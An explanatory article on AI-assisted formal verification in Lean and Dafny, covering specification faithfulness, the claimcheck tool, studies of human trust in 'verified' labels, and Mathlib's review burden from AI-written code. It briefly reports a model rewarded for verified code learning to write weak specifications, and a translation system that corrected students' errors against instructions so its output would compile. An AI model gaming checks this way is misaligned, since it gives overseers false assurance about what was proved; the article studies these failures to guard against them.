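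The difference probably comes from how each program was produced. libcrux's developers wrote the Rust separately from the specification, so a mistake in one didn't carry over to the other. The zero-knowledge program was generated from the flawed model, so it had the same flaw. The same problem arises when an AI agent misreads the requirements and writes both the specification and the program from that misreading. The proof will succeed even though both are wrong.

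### Writing and testing a specification

Ho and colleagues keep SymCrypt's specifications independent of the Rust code. They copy the official standard into Lean line by line, including loops they could have simplified, so that a reviewer can read the two side by side. The specifications are executable, so the team can run them on the standard's published test cases. The team also proves properties the specifications should have, such as decryption reversing encryption. Early in the project, one part of ML-KEM took about six months to verify. A whole new algorithm now takes an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues don't present these times as a measurement of productivity, because the tools changed so much during the project.

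Writing a precise specification can be useful even if the program turns out to be fine. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities but did find missing safety warnings and documentation that wrongly described what functions do.

If there is no standard to copy, somebody has to ask the users what the software should do. Few of them can read a formal specification, but most can judge whether an example behaviour is right. Amster and colleagues mention ARTEMIS, a tool that drafts rules about how a system behaves over time and shows users example behaviours to accept or reject. For sorting, one could ask users whether a program may turn [2, 1] into an empty list. The first specification above allows this and `SortSpec` doesn't, so if they say no, `SortSpec` is the one to choose.

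Another test is to look for the most trivial program that meets the specification. The AlphaVerus system automates this because a model rewarded for verified code may otherwise learn to write weak specifications. One can also count how many deliberately broken programs the specification rejects. The specification must also accept a correct program, since one that no program can meet would reject all the broken ones too.

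These tests are needed because faulty specifications are common even in AI benchmarks. Amster and colleagues report that the vericoding team read the specifications in its benchmark of AI-written verified programs by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the original task. A high score on that benchmark therefore includes some proofs against faulty specifications. In another benchmark, Verus-SpecGym, an AI judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that were caught by running them. It makes sense to run a specification on examples before asking a person or an AI to read it.

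### What claimcheck adds

claimcheck is a tool that uses back-translation to compare a formal specification with the original request. One model does the translating and a second does the comparing.

In one example, the request is for a program that removes the first item of an array. The specification, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requires the output to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. Dafny had verified a program against this specification. The first model correctly described the required output as everything except the last item, and the second noticed that the program would remove the wrong item.

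Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements, 362 of them Dafny specifications and the rest competition mathematics. Some statements contained a planted error. Others had a harmless rewording, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by spotting edits. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful statements accepted and the percentage of unfaithful statements rejected.

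| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the two directly | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Separating the two models accounts for part of the gain. When the first model was also given the request, the share of errors the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the description shifted towards what the user had asked for.

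The advantage may not last. These results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. When Gemini 3.7 Flash compared the texts directly, with the list, it scored between 92 and 96, and a version of claimcheck with the same judge scored at most about one point higher. In an earlier study, direct comparison did better than back-translation. On Lean statements written by AI and graded by people, it scored 0.85 against 0.65, on a scale that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. That study used an older model, but it tested real AI mistakes, whereas claimcheck's were planted. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that back-translation is not always a reliable test of the original translation.

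On the Dafny specifications, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the errors and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the faithful specifications. If it performed equally well on 1,000 specifications, with about 27% of them faulty as in vericoding, it would flag about 313, of which 252 would be faulty, and miss about 15 faulty ones. A person would then have to read only about a third of the specifications. But every specification in the test was short and covered a single function, so the figures may not hold for a large system.

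The *lemmascript-claimcheck* package, listed on Socket, lets programmers write each function's purpose in English next to its formal specification. It checks that the two agree and produces a report of what the code guarantees.

### A review checklist

The list starts with what the user wanted, which is furthest from anything the proof can cover, and works down to the machine.

1. Compare the specification with the request or standard. Try to satisfy it with a program that returns nothing, a constant or its own input, and run it on examples with known answers.
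2. Write down what the specification leaves out, such as running time, memory and the order of tied items. For cryptography, include timing. An attacker may be able to work out a key from how long a calculation takes, and SymCrypt's proofs don't rule this out, so its developers test the compiled programs separately.
3. List the parts of the program that have no theorem. Parsers, wrappers and code for unusual machines deserve the most testing, especially if they handle files or messages from strangers.
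4. Find the preconditions of each main theorem and check that every caller meets them.
5. Run all the proofs from scratch with nothing skipped, and list the axioms. Don't rely on a status page.
6. Find out how the program got into the proof assistant. If a person or an AI system rewrote it, compare the two versions on fresh random inputs. If a tool translated it, read the parts that someone modelled by hand.
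7. Test the finished program on the machines it will run on, because the compiler, runtime and hardware can all be faulty.
8. Repeat the affected checks whenever the code, the specification or the requirements change. A new requirement can make a specification wrong even though every proof still passes.

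## Guarding against misplaced trust in a "verified" label

A "verified" label can make a review checklist look unnecessary, so people may skip it. Over-trust means relying on a result more than the evidence warrants. A reader may assume that Lean code that compiles must prove the paper's headline theorem, which would be wrong for the paper on Lech's conjecture. A user may assume that a proof covers properties it doesn't, for example that lean-zip reads archives safely because its compression is verified. A reviewer may accept an AI summary instead of reading the formal statement. Anyone may check less carefully because a machine has already checked something.

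The opposite mistake, under-trust, is to reject a result or keep rechecking it when the evidence is already good enough. Very few studies have examined either mistake in people who work with formal proofs, so most of the useful evidence comes from related tasks.

### Students with ChatGPT and Dafny

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, ran an experiment with 14 of the 16 students in a master's course on formal methods at the University of Porto. Students had 30 minutes for each of two Dafny problems, one about a queue and one about a search tree, and could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for only one of them. The researchers randomized the order and balanced which problem came with ChatGPT. In one part of each problem, students wrote a program to meet a given specification, and in the other they wrote both the specification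 and the program from a description in ordinary language.

The average grade was 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. All 14 students passed with ChatGPT, but only 5 passed without it. The paper gives the average gain as 5.04 points, which is probably a misprint, because the two averages differ by 8.03, which is also the midpoint of the paper's confidence interval (4.59 to 11.47).

When students used ChatGPT to write both a specification and a program, they scored 2.92 points lower on the specification. ChatGPT therefore helped less with the specification, which Dafny can't check against what the user wanted.

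Seven students trusted ChatGPT's answers and seven didn't. Of those who trusted it, three said its code was accurate and two said they could check its suggestions with Dafny. Being able to check with Dafny is a good reason for trust if someone else has supplied a sound specification. If ChatGPT helped write the specification, it can lead to over-trust, because Dafny confirms only that the program and the specification agree. Four of the students who distrusted ChatGPT pointed to its syntax errors, which are the least dangerous errors it could make because Dafny reports them immediately.

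Students' trust in ChatGPT didn't always match how well they did with it. One student scored zero without ChatGPT and 19 with it, and still distrusted it. Another was tired, got working code quickly and trusted it "strongly". But we can't tell from the experiment how often trust was misplaced, because the researchers planted no errors for the students to catch. Carreira and colleagues also summarize an earlier study of the B-method, another way of writing formal specifications, in which students who trusted ChatGPT less wrote better specifications. Distrust may not be the cause, since stronger students may both write better specifications and trust AI less.

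*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system for translating the steps of a student's written proof into Lean. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). One main cause was that the system revised each translation until it compiled, and sometimes corrected the student's mistake in the process, despite instructions to preserve it. Translations that compiled were therefore less reliable when the student had made a mistake and needed a warning.

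A "verified" label may have little effect on people who don't know the field. Tausch (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked people how much of €10,000 they would let an automated adviser invest. One group received no further information, another learned that an agency had certified the adviser, and a third learned that a formal proof showed that the adviser took their preferences into account. These descriptions had almost no effect on reported trust. The third group seemed to invest more, but the difference was only descriptive. Mathematicians and programmers know what a formal proof is, so they may react more strongly to the label than these participants.

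### Whether reviewers notice a wrong specification

There may not yet be a published experiment that mixes wrong Lean or Dafny specifications with correct ones and counts how many of the wrong ones people notice. The nearest experiments use signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how something may behave over time.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) recruited 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 specifications for a robot in a game of capture the flag. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Half of the specifications were invalid, most of them because they also allowed plans that lost.

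On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, while answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. They were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without looking for a losing one.

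In a follow-up with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, required some participants to produce three winning routes that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing route that satisfied it before calling it invalid. Accuracy was 66% to 67% in the two groups that did this and 62% in the group that only read the specification, which isn't a significant difference. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. The extra work roughly doubled the time, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Participants showed no significant bias towards answering "valid", so the bias found in the earlier study is uncertain.

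The disappointing result makes sense, because three winning routes don't show that every route wins. A single losing route is enough to disprove that claim. Similarly, a single program that satisfies a specification but does the wrong thing, like the sorting program that returns an empty list, shows that the specification is inadequate. It is better to look for such a counterexample than to collect examples that behave as expected.

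Most people in both experiments were new to the task, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an expert reads Lean. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for an expert. One author, who had experience with Lean, reviewed 300 formal problem specifications without AI help. The reviewer compared each component with the problem description and had to back up every reported error with a test case that exposed it. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove correctness found an error in one more. The error rate was highest for the easy problems, at 9.7%, and lowest for the hard ones, at 5.5%. With so few errors the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to skip statements that look simple. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed, but planted errors could help estimate the number.

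People who struggle to judge a formula may do better with well-chosen examples. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that finds examples on which candidate formulas disagree and asks the user to accept or reject them. In one problem, people had to choose a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) for valid calendar dates, but all four candidates were wrong. Of the 50 people who only read the candidates, 26% noticed. In the two groups of 50 that judged examples, 66% and 70% rejected all four. Experience wasn't enough, since none of the 13 regular users of regular expressions who only read the candidates solved both this problem and another tricky one.

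Some of this gain may come from a tendency to reject everything. In a second study, on access-control rules, every problem had a correct candidate, yet people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as readers to reject all of them. They still found the correct rule more often, scoring 60% to 70% against the readers' 40% to 46%. This is a reasonable trade-off for a safety check, because a wrong rejection leads to another attempt, while a wrong acceptance may go unnoticed for years.

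### When people check less

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) summarizes experiments on other kinds of AI advice, in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check. If the same is true of formal proofs, over-trust should be worst for statements with long reading lists, like the classification of finite simple groups, and mildest for those that fit on a few lines. Shorter reading lists might then reduce over-trust as well as save time.

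O'Brien and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had to engage with a problem before seeing the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance but took more effort. Hurley and colleagues note that participants in such studies relied on the AI more appropriately but rated the experience poorly.

Explanations can have the opposite effect. An experiment in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that software engineers trusted the AI system more when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. This finding concerns trust, not whether the engineers made better decisions. In other experiments that O'Brien and colleagues cite, explanations could make people rely on an AI more whether or not it was right. A fluent summary of a Lean theorem could likewise make readers rely on it more, whether or not it is accurate.

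A bare verdict from an AI can mislead too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compares an AI judge with people on two systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The judge rated one system's translations correct for 97.5% of the problems, while people rated them correct for 62.7%. For the other system, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. Judged by the AI's scores alone, the two systems would have seemed about equally good.

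Repeated approval requests may also make people review less carefully. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans that coding agents ask them to approve. Six described skimming the plans, limiting their reading time or letting plans through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues also cite research that links repeated exposure to AI-written code changes with more approvals and fewer comments. That trend could reflect over-trust or a sensible response to better code.

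A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how much checking took place. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably associated with the checks they described, but it rose with their confidence in the AI tool and in themselves.

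### Trusting AI too little

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Each person answered matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted AI-written changes more.

When the survey asked how they verify difficult logic, 52.6% said that they trust a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% said that they trust AI output if the tests pass. The gap is striking, but the two options have different wording, so it doesn't measure the effect of authorship alone. Other answers point the same way:

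| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Being able to reason through all the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if part of it can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve such a change and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

These answers suggest that some reviewers may trust AI too little, blocking AI-written changes backed by evidence they would accept from a person. But lower trust may be justified, since many respondents said that AI code can look right and still miss something about the project, and that there may be no author who can explain it. The survey also records only what people say they do. In an experiment with 385 developers that Rahman and colleagues summarize, labelling a code change as human-written or AI-written had no statistically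 supported effect on whether developers accepted it. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

Who wrote a formal proof should matter less than who wrote ordinary code, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof. If several checkers have accepted a proof and a competent person has audited its statement, rejecting it because an AI wrote it shows too little trust. Authorship does matter in deciding how suspicious to be of the statement and how strict the checks need to be. A reviewer can easily trust too little and too much on the same project, by rereading lemmas that the kernel has already checked and skipping the definitions that it can't validate.

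### What "comes with Lean code" tells a reader

OpenAI's October release shows how much a vague label can leave open. With the main theorem missing from about 38 of the 290 formalizations, the chance that one picked at random is at least meant to state it is 252/290, or 87%. If a fraction q of those 252 statements are faithful and all their proofs are valid, then

P(Lean has proved the main theorem, given Lean code) = 0.87 × q

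If 95% of the statements are faithful, the result is 83%. If 70% are, roughly the rate Zhang and colleagues found for an older AI agent's compiled translations, it is 61%. Nobody has measured the share of faithful statements for this release, so 87% is best read as an upper limit.

The uncertainty grows for someone who relies on several papers. If a survey article cites ten of these theorems at random, there is about a 24% chance that in all ten cases the code is meant to state the main theorem. The average is probably too optimistic for the most famous results, since hard theorems are more likely to have incomplete formalizations.

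A paper's main theorem may have a correct proof in ordinary mathematics that nobody has put into Lean, so the 13% figure doesn't mean that 13% of the theorems are false. A reader who cares about one paper doesn't need the average, and can usually find the headline theorem and check whether it is the right one in a few minutes. The author could spare readers this check by adding a sentence to the announcement.

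### Wording the claim

A precise claim includes the theorem's name and important limits, the checks people ran, and the name of whoever compared the statement with its source. The examples below replace some common labels with precise claims.

| Vague label | More precise wording |
|---|---|
| Comes with Lean code | Lean proves Corollary 5.4. The main theorem has no Lean proof yet. |
| A verified compression library | Lean proves that decompression reverses compression for data under 1 GB. The code that reads ZIP archives has no proof. |
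| Verified in Lean | Three kernels, listed with their versions, accepted the proof on 3 December. It uses only the standard axioms. |
| Statement checked | An AI judge compared the statement with the paper. No person has done so. |

Dates and versions matter because a later bug report can change how much a check can be trusted, as happened with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Stating what nobody has checked also helps, since readers may otherwise assume that the proof covers everything they care about.

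This advice is sensible but seems untested. Tausch varied the kind of assurance people heard about, but not how precisely the claim described it. An easy test would be to give two groups of readers different announcements of the same result and ask each group what Lean has proved.

### Naming reviewers and planting errors

*Verified, not generated* (2026) examines a university course in which experts checked AI-generated study materials and labelled them verified. Students' accounts suggest that the label took the place of their own checking. They trusted the person behind it, whom they knew from tutorials, more than the AI model. The paper warns that such a label can stay in use after the checking has become cursory, especially if the amount of AI material grows faster than the time available to check it. It recommends recording who checked what, and when.

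The EconCSLib dashboard already keeps a similar record for formal statements. Including the reviewer's name lets readers judge their expertise and ask them questions, and may encourage the reviewer to be careful. But the course is evidence that a familiar name affects trust, not that it makes the checking more accurate. A well-known mathematician's name could even increase over-trust if they looked at only part of the work.

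To estimate how many errors a reviewer misses, someone can plant known ones in a copy of the project, such as a missing hypothesis or a swapped quantifier, and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the 12 are about 80% of the total, so about 3 remain. But ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which would leave between 0 and 15 real errors undiscovered.

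Researchers have already used planted errors to test AI judges, including claimcheck. Using them routinely to test human reviewers of formal proofs appears to be new. The errors need to resemble the ones AI systems make, or a good score will give false reassurance. They also add to the reviewer's work, so a project might plant a few in each batch and combine the results over several months.

### Reading the statement before the summary

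A reviewer who knows Lean should first read the formal statement and its definitions, then write down in a sentence or two what the theorem claims and whether it matches the source. Only then should they read the AI's back-translation or verdict and look into any difference. The written answer matters because a reviewer who has read a good summary can easily believe they had understood the statement that way all along.

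The experiments on engaging with a problem before seeing an AI's answer support this order, though they used other tasks. AI models seem to have a similar weakness, since claimcheck caught fewer errors when its first model was also given the request. Nobody appears to have compared the two orders with people reviewing Lean statements.

A reviewer who can't read Lean can't start from the formal statement. Judging examples is the best-tested alternative, but the tool by Prasad and colleagues works only for restricted languages in which software can calculate exactly where two formulas differ. Lean is far too expressive for that in general. If a specification describes a program, someone can often run the program on a few awkward inputs and ask the reviewer whether each result is acceptable. With a theorem about infinite objects, there may be nothing to run, and then the project needs a reviewer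 who can read the formal statement.

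## Managing the review load of a shared library

People who can read formal statements are scarce, and a shared library needs them to do more than audit statements. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can stop once the statement is faithful and the checkers accept the proof. A library's reviewers also have to judge whether other people can build on the code, and somebody has to maintain it for years. A correct proof can therefore take more work to review and maintain than it is worth to the library.

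### Why a library might decline a correct proof

This theorem is true, and its proof takes one command:

```
theorem double_le (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a + a ≤ b + b := by
  omega
```

The theorem would still not be useful in Mathlib. Mathlib already has `add_le_add`, which proves that a ≤ b and c ≤ d together give a + c ≤ b + d for natural numbers, integers, real numbers and many other ordered structures. The new theorem is the case for natural numbers where c = a and d = b. Adding it would give users one more result to search through and maintainers one more to repair.

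Duplicates multiply when new work builds on them. Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, asked Lean's online forum what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained its own copy of Mathlib, with poor code but no placeholders. Joseph Myers, one of Mathlib's reviewers, suspected that the code would be ten times too long at each of several levels: individual proofs, the number of lemmas, and whole theories repeated with slight variations. These factors multiply, so three levels would make the code 1,000 times too long, though this was a guess.

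Upkeep is the other large burden. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 finished formalization projects that AI agents keep compatible with new versions of Lean and Mathlib. (Ilin discloses that AI wrote almost all of the paper beyond its first page.) In three successive upgrades, starting from Lean 4.30, between 64% and 75% of the projects hit compiler errors. In the next three, the share ranged from 2% to 51%. The mathematics in these projects was still correct, but somebody had to repair them before anyone could use them with the new version.

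Mathlib's maintainers take on this work for everything they accept. They therefore don't try to cover all of mathematics, and they steer contributors towards topics that the maintainers understand well enough to look after.

### Mathlib's queue

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* explains the review process. A contributor opens a pull request, and automatic tests compile the code. If the tests pass, the pull request joins the review queue. Anyone may comment, and a team of experienced reviewers can recommend the change, but only a maintainer can accept it. When a reviewer asks for changes, the pull request leaves the queue until the author has made them, then the process starts again.

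In September 2025 Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests, but far fewer were ready for review. The rest were probably unfinished, waiting for their authors or blocked by other changes. The Mathlib Initiative, which works with the maintainers on problems of scale, puts the review backlog at about 300 in its *Roadmap* and calls it the main limit on Mathlib's growth. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites the roadmap for a median wait of about two weeks. The Initiative aimed to answer 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026.

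A review queue grows if pull requests arrive even slightly faster than reviewers handle them. In a steady queue, the number waiting equals the number that arrive each week times the average wait in weeks. If the average wait is two weeks, like the median, a backlog of 300 means about 150 pull requests arrive each week. If arrivals then rise by 10% and reviewers keep working at the same rate, the backlog grows by 15 a week and doubles in 20 weeks.

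The number of people who can accept contributions hasn't kept up. In *Scaling mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) counted 28 maintainers early in 2025. By October there were 26, out of 53 reviewers in all (Rothgang, *Growing mathlib*). Mathlib had 650 contributors then and has over 700 now.

It is hard to tell how much of the strain comes from AI. Commelin (2022), in *mathlib organization*, wrote that maintainers were already having difficulty with the queue, well before AI could write much Lean. There doesn't seem to be a published count of AI-assisted pull requests over time, though maintainers report more spam. Outside Mathlib, Fountoulakis and colleagues found that the number of new public GitHub repositories mentioning Lean 4 or Mathlib rose from about 60 a month in early 2024 to almost 3,000 a month by September 2026. Coding agents account for part of the rise.

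AI also makes it harder to decide what deserves a reviewer's attention. The Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) describes this problem in a programming language project, where polished work no longer shows that its author put effort into it or understood it.

### Rules for contributors who use AI

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but its guide requires them to explain which tools they used and how, to understand everything the AI wrote, and to vouch for all the code they submit. It also asks them to consider whether using AI is necessary, given its ethical, ecological and legal problems.

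The main reason for the strictness is reviewers' time. According to the guide, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards as of March 2026, and meeting them requires the ability to write Lean by hand. If a contributor doesn't want to learn that, "the effort required from the mathlib maintainers is larger than the benefit" of a pull request. The guide gives no measurements to support this, and models have improved a good deal since March. But the argument about effort depends on whether the contributor can answer a reviewer's questions and fix the problems the reviewer finds, which a better model doesn't guarantee.

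The disclosure rule began with a suggestion in September 2025. In *policy proposal*, Rothgang (2025) argued that people and AI make different mistakes, so a reviewer who knows how the code was produced knows what to look for. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer, added that knowing this also changes what feedback is worth giving the author.

Some contributors disagreed. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought the question irrelevant because reviewers should judge a pull request's quality, and nobody asks whether a friend helped with it. Niels Voss warned that if reviewers count AI use against a contribution, people will hide it. The risk seems serious because Mathlib's guide asks for disclosure in the same section that describes AI-written code as inadequate. Reviewers could reduce it by rejecting disclosed work only for faults they can name.

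It is also unclear which uses of AI need to be disclosed. Yakov Pechersky didn't want to report autocompletion, but thought authors should say when AI had written a new definition or theorem statement. That would be a sensible minimum, since the kernel can't detect when a statement doesn't express what its author meant.

PrimeNumberTheorem+, a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results, held a similar discussion. Tao (2026), in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, wanted labels partly so that anyone who later trains AI on the code could tell human work from machine work. Contributors were already trying several methods. Some listed an AI system as co-author of a change, which GitHub records. Pietro Monticone noted which results a person had proved and which ones Aristotle had proved or disproved. Eric Vergo published the log of an entire Claude Code session and found it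 informative to read afterwards. Alex Kontorovich had used Claude to find theorem names and recall syntax, and had pasted in parts of its answers. He asked whether the code counted as AI-generated, and nobody in the discussion settled the question.

Disclosure takes contributors a few minutes and gives reviewers useful context. It depends on contributors' honesty, though, and there is no evidence yet that it shortens reviews.

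### Whether AI code should prove itself elsewhere first

In February 2026 Marcello Paris offered Mathlib a selection of results from a repository of about 28,800 lines written by a group of agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The exchange, *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization* (Paris, 2026), shows why maintainers are wary.

David Loeffler, a number theorist who has worked on Mathlib's zeta function, examined the list and found that many of the results were already in Mathlib. Others weren't theorems. The repository's Jacobi transformation law, for example, was a definition that stated the law without proving it. Another definition was supposed to state an identity about Fejér kernels but stated only `True`. Loeffler concluded that Paris seemed to be copying a model's output without understanding it.

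Paris replied that the unproved statements were deliberate, and that the repository contained 981 proved theorems and lemmas, compared with about 240 definitions of this kind. By that count, most of the content was proved, contrary to Loeffler's impression. But Paris accepted that the description should have been much clearer, and Loeffler had spent time on claims that the author could have checked first.

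Johan Commelin, a Mathlib maintainer giving a personal opinion, argued that AI-generated code is so easy to produce that nobody owes it a review. AI output looks useful and polished whether or not it is. Commelin therefore wants it to go through "extensive battle-testing" in projects that depend on Mathlib before anyone considers it for the library.

This would shift the first round of work to people who need the code and have a reason to fix it. It would also produce better evidence than a quick review, since an awkward definition causes trouble as soon as somebody tries to use it. But nobody has defined what counts as a pass, which makes things difficult for contributors. Paris asked for criteria precise enough to be partly automated, so that authors could improve their code before taking up a reviewer's time. That request is reasonable, and meeting it would help maintainers too.

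### Separate libraries and registries

Buzzard raised the idea of an AI-written library because he thought progress in Mathlib was too slow. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem he was working on needed a lot of theory about elliptic curves, and AI can't prove theorems in areas whose basic concepts nobody has defined in Lean. Several projects outside Mathlib now accept AI-written mathematics.

Kim Morrison and Commelin drafted the most permissive plan, "merely true", in late 2025. The blogger thequantummilkman quotes it in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. Tau Ceti is an integrated library that AI agents write. Palomar is a public registry of results, which Tao compares to a preprint server in *Palomar* (2026). Lean Pool falls between Tau Ceti and Palomar, since it keeps independent projects but also maintains them.

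| Project | What it accepts | Who reviews it | What happens when Lean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely true (proposed) | Any Lean that compiles without `sorry` or added axioms, from an identifiable account | Nobody | Maintainers delete files that no longer compile, and agents may restore them |
| Lean Pool | Complete formalizations of known results, by people or AI | Automatic tests and an AI reviewer, with maintainers overseeing | Agents repair the projects |
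| Tau Ceti | AI-written code that follows a plan approved by people | AI agents, using criteria written by people | Agents repair the library |
| Palomar | A fixed version of a Lean project, by people or AI | `comparator` and a language model | Nothing, since the entry refers to a fixed version |

Morrison said in February that merely true had never launched, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work. Its critic thought deleting broken files would regularly remove large parts of the library, and preferred to replace the broken proofs with `sorry`. Lean Pool's upgrades suggest the worry is justified. If most projects contain at least one broken file, and every file that imports a broken one also fails, a single upgrade could remove a large share of the library.

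Under the proposal, anyone could also rewrite or delete others' work, which might lead to disputes that people would have to settle. But a library with no human review takes no time from Mathlib's reviewers.

#### Tau Ceti

In Tau Ceti, by contrast, people write and review plans, called roadmaps, for the areas of mathematics to cover, and write the criteria that AI reviewers apply. AI agents write the code, respond to the reviews and repair the library almost every time Mathlib changes. The criteria cover unfaithful and vacuous statements, duplication, poor names and lack of generality.

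The project's description calls definitions formalized by AI "a priori, untrustworthy". Trust is meant to build up as agents prove more theorems from a definition and connect it to other areas, rather than come from an AI review alone. Separate tools help people audit long chains of definitions. Further theorems won't expose every wrong definition, so people still need to read the important ones. That can be a lot of reading, as with the 5,600 lines behind the simple-groups theorem.

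Evidence of success is limited so far. In August 2026, the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed nine packages that depended on the library. At least two are the release and development versions of the same software, and some others come from organizations close to the project. Tau Ceti has also built prototypes for comparing AI reviews, with both people and AI as judges, and keeps an archive of evaluation data. Results from these comparisons would be much better evidence than the number of packages.

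Contributors to Mathlib have reasons to be uneasy about an AI-written library. In Buzzard's discussion, Chris Birkbeck feared that once a poor formalization of a topic existed, people would no longer bother to do it properly, or would get little credit for cleaning it up. To address such concerns, Tau Ceti leaves recent research to people who register an intention to work on it, and removes material if it interferes with a student's project. It won't wait for others to formalize standard graduate-level mathematics, and it argues that a merely correct and reusable version shouldn't stop anyone from writing a better one. The project doesn't submit its code to Mathlib, so it doesn't add to Mathlib's review queue, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt any of it. Tau Ceti's contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the project admits that it has no good answer for mathematicians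 who can't afford this.

#### Palomar

Palomar opened for submissions in August 2026. The author supplies a challenge file and a solution for `comparator`, and a plain-language description of the result. The author also provides details of authorship and automation, using Palomar's template. Once `comparator` has accepted the solution, a language model judges whether the description matches the challenge and whether the entry meets some minimum standards. Each published entry includes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments.

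This makes the author do work that each reader would otherwise have to repeat, such as finding the main theorem. The language model should flag a description that claims more than the Lean code proves, although AI judges do miss such errors. The registry does not assess whether a result is new or interesting, and Tao stresses that its checks fall well short of peer review.

Tao's own proof of Sendov's conjecture was the first entry, made as a test on 13 August. Palomar's *Registry entry* from 4 December is number 89. If the numbers are consecutive, the registry gained fewer than 90 entries in its first 16 weeks, while OpenAI's October release alone had 290 theorems with Lean code. Most AI-written proofs are evidently not being added to the registry yet.

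### Finding more human reviewers

Taylor estimates that someone can learn to check Lean statements in about ten hours. Judging whether a definition suits the rest of Mathlib takes much more experience. Mathlib trains reviewers mostly by letting them practise. Its guide welcomes reviews from newcomers and describes the idea that only maintainers can review as a common misconception. People who contribute and review well can join the reviewer team. Mathlib also has written guidelines and regular meetings where people review together.

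A triage dashboard helps reviewers find suitable work. It has separate lists for easy changes, first-time contributors and pull requests that need only a maintainer's approval. A change generally doesn't count as easy if it is longer than 25 lines, adds a definition or alters a theorem's statement. Authors can help by splitting their work into small changes, which get reviewed faster.

In Rothgang's figures from early 2025, members of the reviewer team had recommended about a third of accepted pull requests (1,659 of 4,986) before a maintainer approved them. So reviewers share some of the load, but a maintainer still has to make every final decision, and the figures don't measure how much time the recommendations save.

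### AI as a reviewer

AI can already help with parts of a review that are too varied for a fixed rule but don't need much mathematical judgment. Myers suggested writing detailed instructions for such reviews, as Linux developers have done. Morrison pointed to an existing tool for Mathlib in *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026).

Deciding whether code is ready to accept is much harder. Xie and colleagues collected 15,895 versions of pull requests to Mathlib, all of which compiled. A version counted as ready if Mathlib accepted it, and as not ready if the author later revised it or Mathlib never accepted the pull request. The AI systems could read the code but not the reviewers' comments.

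The researchers tested two coding agents on 500 ready and 500 unready versions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, recognized 92% of the ready versions but only 12% of the unready ones. About 53% of the versions it approved were ready, compared with 50% of the whole sample, so its approval was almost no evidence that a version was ready. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized 38% of the ready versions and 12% of the unready ones, partly because it often ran out of time or gave its answer in the wrong format.

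Both agents did slightly better at ranking. Codex would score a random ready version above a random unready one about 61% of the time. That might help reviewers choose what to review first, but not decide which versions are ready.

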